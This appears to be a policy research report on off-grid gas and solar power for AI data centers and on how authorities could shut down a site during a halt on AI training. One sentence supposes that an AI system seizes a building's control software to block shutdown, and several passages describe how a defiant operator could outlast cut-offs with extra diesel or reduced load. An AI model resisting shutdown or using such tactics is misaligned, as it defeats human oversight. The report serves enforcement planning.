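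The off-grid share of all planned capacity has not grown in the same way. It was 30 percent in February, according to *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (Marshall, 2026), and a little over 25 percent in June. Plans for data centers on the grid evidently grew at least as fast as plans for those off it.

Most of this capacity has not been built. In June, 60 percent was only announced, 36 percent had permits, 1.2 percent was under construction and 2.2 percent was operating. A permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW plant in Texas was authorised in under four weeks for a $900 fee, through a process that doesn't require a tenant, financing or a gas supply. The developers of another Texas campus, Nexus Hubbard, applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generators but have a gas contract that could run about 750 MW, so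 an estimate of its capacity based on the permit application would be about seven times one based on the fuel contract.

A few giant proposals also greatly affect the totals. Fermi America plans up to 17 GW at a site in Amarillo, Texas, and describes the project on its website as under construction. But satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months, and the company had no tenant, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

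The energy research firm BloombergNEF reached a high total before Cleanview did. In March it counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas generation in 115 projects worldwide, of which about 7.5 GW was under construction, and 2 GW already operating (Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)). The planned total is twice Cleanview's February figure. Almost 90 percent of BloombergNEF's projects are in the United States, so its wider geography can explain only a little of the gap. BloombergNEF probably counts projects at an earlier stage than Cleanview does.

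Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026) gives the largest count of generators, at 177 GW of planned gas capacity. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that opposes these plants, worked with a group called the Better Data Center Project. Nine proposals of 4.5 GW or more account for at least 40 GW of the total. The total also isn't independent evidence, because the sources listed in Better Data Center Project's *Where is "Bring Your Own Power" being built?* (2026) include Cleanview's count and three other trackers, which the group supplemented with its own checks.

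S&P Global's even larger figure of 186 GW is the total capacity of the data centers in 130 North American projects that plan some on-site generation (DiChristopher and Staines, 2026). A 1,000 MW data center that planned 200 MW of generators would add 1,000 MW to this total and 200 MW to Cleanview's.

SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter power equipment for AI sites, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter of 2026. These orders are much stronger evidence of intent than announcements, because buyers have to pay deposits. But some buyers are speculators with no site, and a resale market for turbines has begun to appear.

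The smallest count, from the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge, may be the most relevant to a halt because it includes only projects where on-site power is the main supply. According to Axios, the firm counted 12 such projects in July, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity.

### How much of it will be built

Forecasts for 2030 vary less than the counts of plans do, at least as a share of new data centers. Enverus expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 GW of the data center demand added in the US from 2026 to 2030, about 36 percent of the total. S&P Global expects 22 to 32 GW in North America, or 26 percent. In autumn 2025, the consultancy McKinsey put the share at between a quarter and a third. SemiAnalysis predicts a much higher share, with behind-the-meter power supplying well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

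Forecasters disagree more about how many data centers companies will build. Enverus's figures imply about 62 GW of additions in five years, and S&P Global's imply 85 to 123 GW. SemiAnalysis expects annual additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, or roughly 260 GW in total if growth is steady. If SemiAnalysis is right, developers will be buying over 50 GW of on-site generating equipment a year by 2029, more than Enverus expects for all industrial sites in five years.

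Cleanview forecast in June that 5 GW would be operating by the end of 2027 if many projects run late, and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant is on time. Its latest figure for operating capacity is already almost 5 GW.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it measures | Running | Planned or expected | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview (Thomas) | June | Generators at US data centers | 2 GW; about 3 GW expected by end of 2026 | About 90 GW at 59 sites | Permits, filings, satellite images | Sells the project data |
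| Cleanview (Newsroom America) | November | Gas generators at US data centers | 4.9 GW | Over 115 GW at more than 100 plants | As above, now by generating unit | Sells the project data |
| BloombergNEF (Bloomberg Law) | March | On-site gas generators worldwide | 2 GW | 114 GW in 115 projects | Permits, news, company announcements | Sells energy research |
| S&P Global (DiChristopher and Staines) | May | North American data centers planning on-site power | Not given | 186 GW of data centers; 22–32 GW of demand served by 2030 | Project tracking and forecast | Sells energy data |
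| Occam Edge (Axios) | July | Projects with on-site power as main supply | Not given | 10.6 GW in 12 projects | Project tracking | Sells risk analysis |
| Enverus (Haubert) | August | US data center demand served on site | Not given | 22.5 GW added 2026–2030 | Forecast from its own energy data | Sells data to energy producers |
| SemiAnalysis (Holbrook and colleagues) | September | Computing equipment running; generators ordered | About 3 GW | 75 GW of binding orders | Orders tracked by project | Sells energy and data center models |
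| Earthjustice | October | Planned gas generators for US data centers | Not given | 177 GW | Other trackers, permits, news | Campaigns against the plants |

Almost all of these organisations gain when the subject gets attention, but that doesn't explain the differences between their forecasts very well. Enverus, for example, sells to most American energy producers, who would like to hear that demand for gas is booming, yet its forecast is one of the lowest.

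### Behind the meter but still connected

For a halt, what matters is how much of its load a site can carry alone. Holbrook and colleagues give three examples of a 1,000 MW data center that can use both its own generators and the grid:

- With 250 MW of generators and a 1,000 MW grid connection, the site loses three-quarters of its power if the utility cuts it off.
- With 1,200 MW of generators and a 1,000 MW connection, it can keep running at full load.
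- With 1,200 MW of generators and a 250 MW connection, it can also keep running at full load.

All three are connected to the grid, and a count of behind-the-meter generation would include them. Texas has rules for the last kind of site. For instance, a 1,000 MW data center could agree to draw at most 100 MW from the grid and supply the rest itself.

A site can also have a grid connection that only lets it export surplus power. Engineers would not call this off-grid, because the site's generators still run in step with the network and benefit from its stability. But the utility supplies none of the site's power, so it cannot shut the site down by withholding electricity.

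Many developers plan to start off the grid and connect later. Amazon has bought a site in Pecos County, Texas, where it plans a gas plant of up to 7.65 GW with no connection to the state grid at first. The company describes the campus as "designed to transition to grid-connected service", as Thomas reported in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (2026). Meta's data center in El Paso will run for its first five years on 813 small gas generators totaling 366 MW, and may then connect to the local utility's system.

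Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, is the clearest exception. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Meta designed it never to connect to the PJM grid. But Meta doesn't seem to have a general policy of staying off the grid. Its gas-powered site at Bowling Green, also in Ohio, is a few hundred feet from a large substation, and the company has told local officials that it will pay for substations and transmission lines.

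### Colossus, Vantage and Abilene

xAI started the trend in Memphis. It brought in mobile gas generators from June 2024 and had its first cluster of chips running by early September, about four months after work on the site began. Thomas estimates that a similar data center waiting for a grid connection in Virginia would have opened in 2031.

Running the chips off the grid was harder than xAI expected. The load at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and these swings wear out the shafts of turbines and generators. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load. Colossus 1 has since connected to the grid, and xAI sells the site's computing to Anthropic. xAI built another gas plant for Colossus 2, just across the state line in Mississippi. In spring 2026, satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines across the two sites.

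A data center that starts off the grid and connects later may be harder to stop by cutting its grid power than one connected from the start. The generators that once powered the whole site can stay on as backup, and developers like this plan because it saves them the cost of diesel generators. Gas turbines fed by a pipeline can also run longer than diesel generators that depend on a tank. Colossus 1's return to the grid therefore does not necessarily mean that a utility could shut it down.

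Vantage's data center in Sterling, Virginia, is much smaller and, as of June 2026, runs entirely off the grid. The local utility told Vantage that a connection would take many years, so the company trucked in eight 16.5 MW gas turbines. They have run day and night since September 2025, supplying all of the site's power, and are within a few hundred feet of some houses. Vantage still plans to connect to the grid eventually.

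In July 2026 the turbines at an off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours, and the site ran on backup diesel generators. Axios did not name the site, but it was probably Vantage's, the only Virginia site on Cleanview's June list of operating projects. Because an off-grid site may have its own backup power, stopping its main generators doesn't necessarily stop its computers.

At Stargate Abilene, the developer, Crusoe, ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024 and nineteen more in June 2025, close to 1 GW in total. It finished installing the first ten in January 2026. OpenAI used them to begin large training runs before the full grid connection was ready, and the plan is for them to become backup once the connection proves reliable. The site has reportedly gone offline for days at a time because of trouble with power and cooling equipment, which disrupts training less than it would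 a service with customers waiting.

### Gas, fuel cells and solar

Natural gas accounts for most on-site generation in every count. S&P Global puts gas at more than 80 percent of announced on-site generation, and Earthjustice expects it to make up about 80 percent over the next five years. Enverus's forecast is higher, at about 94 percent (29.6 GW of the 31.6 GW of generators).

The gas figures usually include fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. Fuel cells account for 4.8 GW of Enverus's total. Bloom Energy, which makes nearly all the fuel cells for this market, accounts for 14 percent of the permitted equipment in Cleanview's June count. Developers choose fuel cells partly because they emit much less of the pollution that delays air permits. For enforcing a halt, fuel cells are much the same as turbines, because both stop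 running when their gas supply stops.

Solar power supplies a negligible share of off-grid AI computing so far. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Those 12 MW equal about 0.2 percent of the gas capacity now operating. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most developers choose gas because the changing output of solar and wind is hard to manage without a grid. Some promise renewables later. The developers of Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, have committed to 500 MW of renewables by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032, alongside 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

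### Why islanding may stay a niche

Some people who build these systems doubt that many sites will stay off the grid. Gia Clark of the energy company Engie expects most to connect eventually, because an isolated plant could lose its value if technology, fuel prices or climate policy changed. Google's head of data center energy, Amanda Peterson Corio, objects that off-grid sites are wasteful, because they need extra generators to be as reliable as the grid, and some of those would sit idle for most of the year when they could be supplying other customers.

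Tim Hade, a former microgrid developer who co-founded Brightfield AI, thinks off-grid power will be "a specialty service". He says that designers need to know how a site's load will behave down to the millisecond, and that nobody yet knows this for a 1 GW training site. Christian Okoye of Occam Edge compares the planned capacity to the "dark fiber" of the dotcom bust, cables that companies laid and then had no use for.

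SemiAnalysis's reply is mostly about money. A power plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs around $5 billion, and Holbrook and colleagues think the site could bring in $100 billion a year by selling access to AI models. That revenue would cover the plant's cost in under three weeks. Thomas's estimate of revenue is much lower, at $10 to 12 billion a year, in line with a contract to rent computing capacity. At that rate, covering the cost would take five or six months. On either estimate, a developer facing a wait of several years for a grid connection should build the plant.

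AI companies have also become less demanding about reliability. Meta aims for only 99 percent uptime at many of its AI data centers, which allows more than three and a half days of outages a year. An off-grid site that can accept that much downtime needs far fewer spare generators, which somewhat weakens Peterson Corio's objection.

The sceptics are probably right that few sites will stay off the grid permanently. Even SemiAnalysis says that most behind-the-meter sites plan to connect later. But it looks more likely than it did in the spring that large sites can run on their own power, now that several gigawatts are operating. The number of sites that could run without the grid is growing quickly, and it matters more for a halt than the number that never connect.

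### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. BloombergNEF's count is worldwide, but only about a dozen of its 115 projects are outside the United States. The 2 GW BloombergNEF found operating in March roughly equals the capacity of the four American sites on Cleanview's June list, which leaves very little operating capacity for the rest of the world.

Part of the explanation may be that American projects are easier to see. BloombergNEF works from permits, news reports and company announcements, a method that would miss sites in countries that publish little. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, has found more than 1,000 GW of gas-fired capacity in development worldwide, about a quarter of it in the United States, according to Grist. More than a third of the American capacity, roughly 85 GW, is for data centers, which is close to Cleanview's June figure.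 The figures don't show how much of the other 750 GW is for data centers in China, the Gulf states or elsewhere. An international moratorium would have to cover those countries too, where the amount of off-grid computing is still mostly unknown.

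## Whether solar panels and batteries can carry a data center

An off-grid data center that burns gas still depends on its fuel supply. Once a data center with solar panels and batteries is running, no utility or pipeline company can shut it down by cutting off electricity or gas.

Running a data center on solar panels and batteries looks technically possible in sunny places, if the operator has several square miles of land and can accept a few days of outages a year. The electricity would probably cost at least twice as much as electricity from a large gas plant. AI companies could afford that, but so far they have mostly bought gas generators, which they can also get running quickly.

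### Sizing a 100 MW site

A constant load of 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh a day. Solar panels have a low capacity factor because they produce nothing at night and little in the early morning and late afternoon. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) uses 28.4 percent for West Texas. If the site could use all the output as it was produced, it would need about 350 MW of panels (100 ÷ 0.284).

But much of the output has to pass through batteries, which waste some of it. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, puts winter darkness in the middle latitudes at roughly 15 hours, so the batteries have to deliver 1,500 MWh before the sun returns. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, assume that batteries give back 90 percent of the energy that goes into them. The panels must then produce 900 MWh for the nine hours of daylight and 1,500 ÷ 0.9, or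 about 1,670 MWh, for the night:

(900 + 1,670) MWh ÷ (24 h × 0.284) ≈ 377 MW

This is enough for an average day, but panels produce less in winter. If a clear midwinter day yields two-thirds of the yearly average, the site needs about 565 MW of panels.

If three overcast days in a row each brought a third of the usual winter output, about 860 MWh, the panels would nearly cover the daytime load but leave nothing to recharge the batteries. The batteries would then have to power the site for four nights on one charge, which takes 6,000 MWh of storage, four times as much as before. Alternatively, the operator could triple the panel capacity to about 1,700 MW. The site would then produce a full day's electricity even under cloud, and one night's storage would be enough.

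Detailed models fall between these extremes and allow some outages. Newkirk and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley describe an example data center in southern California with 50,000 H100s, 447 MW of panels, and 264 MW of four-hour batteries (1,056 MWh). The servers draw about 46 MW on average, or around 50 MW with cooling. Scaled up to a constant 100 MW, the design would have roughly 890 MW of panels and 2,100 MWh of storage.

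The model's design therefore uses extra panels rather than many days of storage. In a similar design for Albuquerque, the panels' peak output is about eight times the site's load, so that the site has enough power on days with little sun. On a typical summer day, the batteries fill within the first few hours of sun, and most of the midday output goes unused.

Ember, an energy research group, found in *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) that 5 kW of fixed panels and a 17 kWh battery could supply a steady 1 kW on an average day in Las Vegas. For year-round supply, Ember modeled 6 kW of panels and the same battery for each kilowatt of load. In Muscat, Oman, this met the full load in 99 percent of hours.

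The table scales these designs to 100 MW. The land figures use Newkirk and colleagues' assumption of 4.17 acres for each megawatt of panels.

| Design | Panels (MW) | Storage (MWh) | Land for panels (square miles) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, average day | 377 | 1,500 | 2.5 | Average sun and one long night |
| Worked example, midwinter | 565 | 1,500 | 3.7 | Clear winter days and one long night |
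| S&P Global, West Texas | 431 | 1,440 | 2.8 | Average conditions |
| Ember, sunniest regions | 600 | 1,700 | 3.9 | Up to 97 percent of a constant supply, or more in a few cities |
| Newkirk and colleagues, southern California | 890 | 2,100 | 5.8 | The full load in 99 percent of hours |

Land is a serious constraint for the largest sites. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, by the computer engineer Steven Reinhardt, describes a 500 MW example with 19.7 square miles of solar farm, slightly less than the area of Manhattan. The batteries would take up 0.12 square miles, and the gas generators, which supply about a tenth of the energy, would take up 0.04. At the paper's ratios, a 1 GW site without gas would need around 40 to 60 square miles, which would be hard to hide.

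Buying that much land adds little to the cost of the power. The difficulty is finding a single sunny block of that size where building is allowed. The American Southwest has enough suitable land for more than 1,200 GW of data centers, according to the study behind Reinhardt's example.

### The cost of the last few percent

A December 2024 study by Kyle Baranko and four co-authors did much to popularize the idea of running data centers on off-grid solar power. They modeled thousands of combinations of panels, batteries and backup gas generators for data centers that don't need perfect reliability, and summarized the results in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. A system that got 44 percent of its energy from the sun cost nearly the same as gas alone. At 90 percent solar, electricity cost $23 per MWh more than gas alone. One of the five develops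 projects for a microgrid company, so the group had some stake in the results.

For a 100 MW site, $23 per MWh comes to about $20 million a year. By IFP's figures, the site's chips would cost about 40 times as much, so an AI company that wanted 90 percent solar could easily afford it.

If an authority cut off their gas, the 44 percent system would lose more than half its energy and probably be dark most nights. The 90 percent system could keep running through most of the year, with outages mostly in cloudy spells and winter. A count of "gas-powered" sites could include both systems despite this difference.

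Ember's work shows how cost climbs with the solar share. Las Vegas could get 60 percent of a constant supply from solar and batteries at $65 per MWh, according to the energy podcast Volts. Ember puts the cost of reaching 97 percent at $104 per MWh, averaged over all the electricity delivered. The extra 37 percentage points are much more expensive than the average suggests:

($104 × 0.97 − $65 × 0.60) ÷ 0.37 ≈ $167 per MWh

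The less often a battery is used, the more each MWh it delivers costs. A battery that moves electricity from day to night discharges every day, while one kept for three cloudy days in January may discharge only a few times a year. Suppose a battery costs $120 per kWh of capacity and lasts 20 years, ignoring interest and upkeep. Each MWh it delivers costs about $16 if it discharges fully every day, and $1,200 if it does so five times a year.

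Batteries can now supply solar power through an ordinary night at quite a low cost. pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) reports Ember's estimate that storage costs $65 per MWh shifted. Balkan Green Energy News explains that storing half of a day's solar output therefore adds about $33 per MWh to the global average solar price of $43, for a total of $76 per MWh for electricity spread over day and night. That price doesn't cover a constant supply through the year, though enthusiasts sometimes quote it as if it did.

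S&P Global compared solar and gas for a 627 MW data center in West Texas opening in 2028. Before tax credits, solar with ten-hour batteries would cost $130 per MWh, compared with $61 for an efficient gas plant. Over 20 years, the totals would be $6.2 billion for solar and $2.9 billion for gas. Neither estimate covers uninterrupted power. The solar system would fail during several cloudy days in a row, or when snow stayed on the panels. The gas plant would be down for up to 9 percent of the year, mostly for planned maintenance, and S&P Global included no backup for it.

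Newkirk and colleagues estimate a much higher $270 per MWh for West Texas, because their system has to supply the full load in 99 percent of hours. They also include replacing the batteries after 13 years. Their estimate is for a site with 100,000 H100s and the cheaper of two electrical designs. It is in 2022 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would widen the gap with S&P Global's figure.

Across the United States, the cost of power from solar panels and batteries follows the sunlight in a site's worst five-day period far more closely than its annual total. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry location in western Colorado with a foggy one in northern California. Both get about the same amount of sunlight in a year, but the cost is $210 per MWh in Colorado and $610 in California.

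The study's weather data probably make solar look slightly too cheap. The study designed each system for a "typical" year, which engineers assemble from ordinary months and which therefore tends to leave out the worst cloudy stretches of a decade. When it redesigned systems at 28 locations for each actual year from 2010 to 2023, it found that the typical year understated the average cost by 4.5 percent.

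Storing hydrogen underground is one way to cover the long gaps in solar output. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* estimates that a 1 GW off-grid site would save $1.1 billion a year by storing hydrogen in salt caverns rather than relying on batteries alone. That is about $125 per MWh used, almost as much as S&P Global's entire estimate for solar power. The saving is large mostly because it is expensive to make batteries cover a whole winter. A site with a full cavern could also run through the dark months without deliveries, though it would have to be near suitable salt deposits.

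### Battery and solar prices

A complete battery system cost about $165 per kWh in 2024, around 40 percent less than a year earlier, and bids in Saudi Arabia in 2025 were as low as $72, according to TaiyangNews' *Batteries Can Unlock '24/365 Solar Generation', Says Ember*. These prices exclude installation and the grid connection, for which Ember adds about $50 per kWh. An operator who could buy at the Saudi price would pay around $120 per kWh for a working system.

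Prices are higher in the United States. S&P Global estimates that a ten-hour battery costs $2,103 per kilowatt of power, or $210 per kWh. It estimates that solar farms cost $1,118 per kilowatt, compared with $2,293 for the gas plant. But the solar design needs 4.3 kilowatts of panels for each kilowatt of load, so the panels alone cost more than twice as much as the gas plant.

Cheaper batteries alone wouldn't make S&P Global's solar system competitive with gas. At $120 per kWh, its 9,030 MWh of storage would cost $1.1 billion instead of $1.9 billion. The 20-year total would fall from $6.2 billion to about $5.4 billion, still nearly twice the cost of gas. Cheaper batteries would help more at a site that needed many days of storage.

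### Speed against price

Newkirk and colleagues nevertheless find that solar with batteries is the best choice in most of the United States. They divided the country into 4,317 areas and simulated each kind of power supply hour by hour. For each area they found the cheapest system that met the 99 percent requirement, then added the value of the computing lost while the chips waited for power:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

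All the terms are discounted at 7 percent a year. Lost computing is valued at $2.40 an hour for each H100, the price of renting one, so a year's delay loses about $21,000 of computing per chip. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1 kW, so each kWh supports roughly $2.40 of computing. Solar electricity in West Texas costs $0.27 per kWh, so the $21,000 would buy almost nine years of it for that chip.

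With numbers like these, the fastest source of power to build is nearly always the cheapest. Newkirk and colleagues assume two years to build a solar site, about four for a gas plant, and two and a half to five for a grid connection. On those assumptions, solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. If a gas plant takes three years instead, solar is cheapest in 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent. An earlier version, *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, found solar cheapest in 70 to 89 percent of locations, depending on how long gas took, so the revised result is more sensitive to that delay.

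The winning solar design runs on direct current (DC) throughout. Panels produce DC, batteries store it and chips use it, but most data centers distribute alternating current (AC), so a typical solar site has to convert its power to AC and back. Avoiding these conversions cuts the cost by 18 percent on average. But engineers have not agreed on standards for all-DC systems, some of the safety equipment isn't on the market yet, and most electricians have trained on AC, so a company in a hurry may not want to be the first to try the design at 100 MW.

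Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Curcio compared nine on-site technologies with grid electricity and found that "nothing beats the wire". An efficient gas plant generates power at $47 per MWh, but the full cost of supplying a site, including charges such as the utility's standby service, is about $114. Grid power costs $92, including the price increases that data centers cause.

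The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Newkirk and colleagues also find that the grid is usually cheapest if speed doesn't matter, and Curcio accepts that waiting times, not electricity prices, now determine where companies can build. Curcio's answer is more useful to a company that can connect to the grid soon, while Newkirk and colleagues' answer is more useful to one whose chips would sit idle for years waiting for a connection.

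Curcio also assumes a different battery from Newkirk and colleagues. Curcio finds that four-hour storage can supply at most about 18 percent of a site's annual energy. This is close to the 17 percent that a battery with the same power rating as the site would supply if it discharged fully once a day, covering four hours out of 24. Newkirk and colleagues' example uses four-hour batteries with about four times the site's power rating, so they can power the site all night. Curcio's limit therefore doesn't show that solar and batteries can't run a data center.

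The comparison also depends on how much a chip-hour is worth. DC solar and the grid break even in the median location at $1.61 an hour for each H100. If rents fell below that, the grid would be the better choice in more than half the country. Newkirk and colleagues leave out the cost of upgrading the grid for a new data center, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is. But they also assume that developers can get land for a solar farm without delay, which favors solar.

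The assumption about gas looks the weakest. Newkirk and colleagues model new turbines that take three years to arrive, and leave out the engines and fuel cells that many developers now buy. Crusoe's first turbines at Abilene took 13 months, and xAI's mobile generators in Memphis took less. If a company can get gas generators that fast, solar is no faster and costs more at most large sites. Even in sunny Colorado, gas becomes cheaper than DC solar above about 30 MW.

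So the 85 percent figure is better understood as what could happen if gas equipment became scarce. Newkirk and colleagues expect rental turbines to run out as companies keep building. Until then, it makes sense for developers to prefer gas, and anyone enforcing a halt will mostly have to deal with sites that need a gas pipeline.

### An operator who accepts outages

Most of these costs depend on a commercial standard of reliability. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising uptime from 90 to 99 percent yields extra computing worth about $0.20 per kWh, which is more than it costs in every American climate zone they tested except Seattle's. Raising it to 99.9 percent isn't worth the cost in any of the zones. Meta's target of 99 percent uptime for many AI data centers is therefore about what a well-designed solar site could provide.

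An operator defying a halt could accept much less reliable power than a commercial data center needs. The operator could pause training when the batteries run down and resume from a checkpoint when the sun returns, or switch off some of the chips in bad weather and keep the rest running. Newkirk and colleagues treat the load as fixed and say that a flexible site would do better than their estimates. A solar farm too small for a commercial data center may therefore be adequate for a prohibited training run that can take a few extra weeks.

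Waiting for the equipment to wear out wouldn't help an authority much. In Newkirk and colleagues' designs, the batteries still have about 89 percent of their original capacity after 13 years because they rarely discharge deeply or fast. The panels lose 1 percent of their output in the first year and about half a percent a year after that. The site would need maintenance and spare parts, but the parts are much easier to stockpile than years' worth of gas.

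Governments could delay new solar-powered sites by restricting equipment, but this would not stop the sites already running. An expert whom Newkirk and colleagues consulted put the typical delivery time for a large order of battery material at 12 months from existing suppliers. If export restrictions forced buyers to develop a new source, delivery would take 18 to 36 months.

### What companies have built

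The best-known working example is Crusoe and Redwood Materials' small site in Nevada. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* describes it as an attempt, with the solar company Erthos, to show that a system for smaller data centers works. At the ratio of panel capacity to load in Newkirk and colleagues' example, the site's 12 MW of panels could carry a constant load of less than 2 MW without the grid, enough for one or two thousand H100s. A 100 MW site would be at least fifty times larger.

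Writing in August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no off-grid data center powered mostly by solar. The panels and batteries are ordinary products, but a 500 MW site would have about 5 million panels. The software to coordinate them with the batteries and a fast-changing AI load did not yet exist. Large solar farms have had trouble with electrical disturbances even when connected to the grid. Reinhardt's company, XFR, works on the analytics such sites would need, so it would benefit from more attention to the problem.

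Reinhardt proposes proving the technology in stages. A 1 MW system would have to run reliably for several months, then do so again while engineers caused faults and wild swings in the load. They would repeat both tests at 10 MW and 100 MW. A full 500 MW site would cost $25 to $30 billion including the data center, too much for any equipment maker to build as a test, so the largest trials would have to be at a customer's site.

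Financing may be as hard as the engineering. Christian Okoye of Occam Edge told Axios that investors know little about how reliable off-grid data centers are and may decide not to back them. Gas projects face the same doubt, but their developers can show investors several gigawatts of running plants. Developers of a large solar site would have to borrow money for a design that nobody has yet operated at that size.

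## Shutting down a known site: grid, gas and solar compared

Suppose a government orders a known data center to stop. The site uses 100 MW, enough for about 70,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. It could be connected to the grid with diesel generators as backup, or it could run off-grid on either pipeline gas or solar panels and batteries.

If the operator obeys, all three versions can stop within minutes. If the operator refuses, cutting off outside supplies wouldn't stop the solar site. It would probably stop the grid-tied and gas-fired sites eventually, but their diesel could keep them running for a day or more. That delay matters in an emergency because 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in under three hours. A government that needs to stop a defiant operator quickly will usually have to send people into the building, whatever its power source.

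### When the operator obeys

A willing operator can stop all jobs in software, shut down the servers and then open the breakers that feed the halls. Large data centers usually also have an emergency power-off control or a main disconnect, mostly to protect staff and fire crews. None of this depends on where the electricity comes from. At a company with a rule like OpenAI's, which gives responders 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, deciding to shut down could take longer than doing it.

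The staff also have to disable the backup systems. A data center's generators start automatically when power is lost, so someone must lock them out before opening the incoming breaker. At the gas-fired site, the staff must lock out both the turbines and any diesel generators that back them up. At the solar site, they have to disconnect the batteries from the data halls. The panels stay live whenever the sun is up, which is harmless with no load connected.

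Staff who are willing to shut the site down may still fail if an AI system has taken over the building's control software. They would then need breakers that they can open by hand and that software can't close again.

### Cutting off the grid-tied site

The utility can usually open the breakers on the site's feeds from its control room. Utilities have dropped much larger loads at short notice. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered them to cut about 10,500 MW of load on the first day of the emergency, equal to the load of 105 such sites. Federal investigators later put the peak at around 20,000 MW. But these were rotating outages across whole neighborhoods, meant to save the grid, and a data center with working generators could have kept running through them.

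Kazakhstan's state grid company made a more selective cut in January 2022, when it stopped supplying cryptocurrency miners because the country was short of electricity. This is the closest precedent for halting one kind of computing through the grid. The company could single out miners because it knew which customers they were. Miners seldom pay for backup generators, since an outage costs them only lost income, so the cut probably stopped most of the machines it reached.

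An AI site with generators, by contrast, can switch to its own power when the grid supply is disturbed. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how such sites do this (NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid). Some use a spinning flywheel instead of the usual UPS batteries to supply power while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Some data centers also switch to backup after about three voltage disturbances in a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand.

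The review covers an evening in July 2024 when a failed lightning arrester caused six faults on one line in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid, although no utility equipment had disconnected it, and 1,260 MW did not return for hours.

How long a site can stay on backup power depends mostly on its diesel supply. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings many data centers follow, calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Large diesel generators burn roughly 0.07 gallons per kWh, so a 100 MW site needs 7,000 gallons an hour, or 168,000 gallons a day. Delivering that much would take nearly twenty large road tankers a day, which police could turn back at the gate. But an operator who expected this could install bigger tanks, or run only a quarter of the chips to make 12 hours of fuel last two days.

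Recent US emergency orders use this ability to run without the grid. PJM applied for an order on 27 June 2026, ahead of a heat wave, and received one three days later that lasted until 3 July, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The order let PJM direct backup generation at large sites to run as a last resort, before or during the stage of a grid emergency at which utilities may cut off ordinary customers. *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (The Energy Mag, 2026) explains that PJM had defined large sites as those with a peak load of at least 50 MW. PJM's request also covered batteries, and generators that don't run in step with the grid, according to the text of the order (Department of Energy, 2026). *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that another federal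 order in October also allowed for moving large customers to backup power.

These orders are useful precedents for acting quickly and for federal authority over generators on private premises. But they free up electricity for everyone else by requiring data centers to use their own generators, which keeps the computers running. A halt would require the opposite order, to keep those generators off. The June order was also a response to a shortage of electricity, not to anything the computers were doing.

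### Cutting off the gas-fired site

Vantage's off-grid data center in Sterling, Virginia, is a real site of almost exactly this size. It has 96 MW of computing equipment and eight turbines that burn gas from an underground pipeline running along the site, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*.

The company that runs the pipeline can close a valve, and the turbines then have only the gas left in the pipe. A simple turbine turns about 35 percent of the energy in gas into electricity, so 100 MW takes close to a million cubic feet of gas an hour. Suppose the valve is a mile away on a 12-inch pipe at 500 pounds per square inch. That mile of pipe holds about 145,000 cubic feet, measured at normal pressure:

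145,000 ÷ 1,000,000 per hour ≈ 0.145 hours, or about nine minutes

The turbines would stop sooner than that, because they need the gas to arrive at high pressure.

At Vantage's site, cutting off the gas would still leave diesel power. The site has 51 diesel units, including 40 emergency generators with a combined output of about 110 MW, which is enough for all the computing equipment and probably its cooling too. Two of the other units are there to start the turbines without outside power, so the site could also restart by itself once the gas returned.

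The 24-hour turbine failure in Virginia in July 2026, probably at this site, was close to a test of a gas cut-off. The cause was a fault, but closing the gas valve would also have left the site without its turbines. The site evidently ran on diesel for the full day, and Axios reported that neighbors complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise. Northern Virginia Magazine also covered complaints about Vantage's backup generators, which supports the identification. It is unclear whether the tanks held a day's worth of fuel or trucks refilled them, a difference that would matter a great deal in a siege.

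A company that accepts some outages might save money by leaving out diesel backup at a gas-fired site. Such a site is much easier to stop, because closing the gas valve would end the computing within minutes. A utility would take longer to stop a grid-tied site with full diesel tanks. An off-grid site therefore isn't always harder to cut off than one on the grid, and the authority has to know beforehand what backup a site has.

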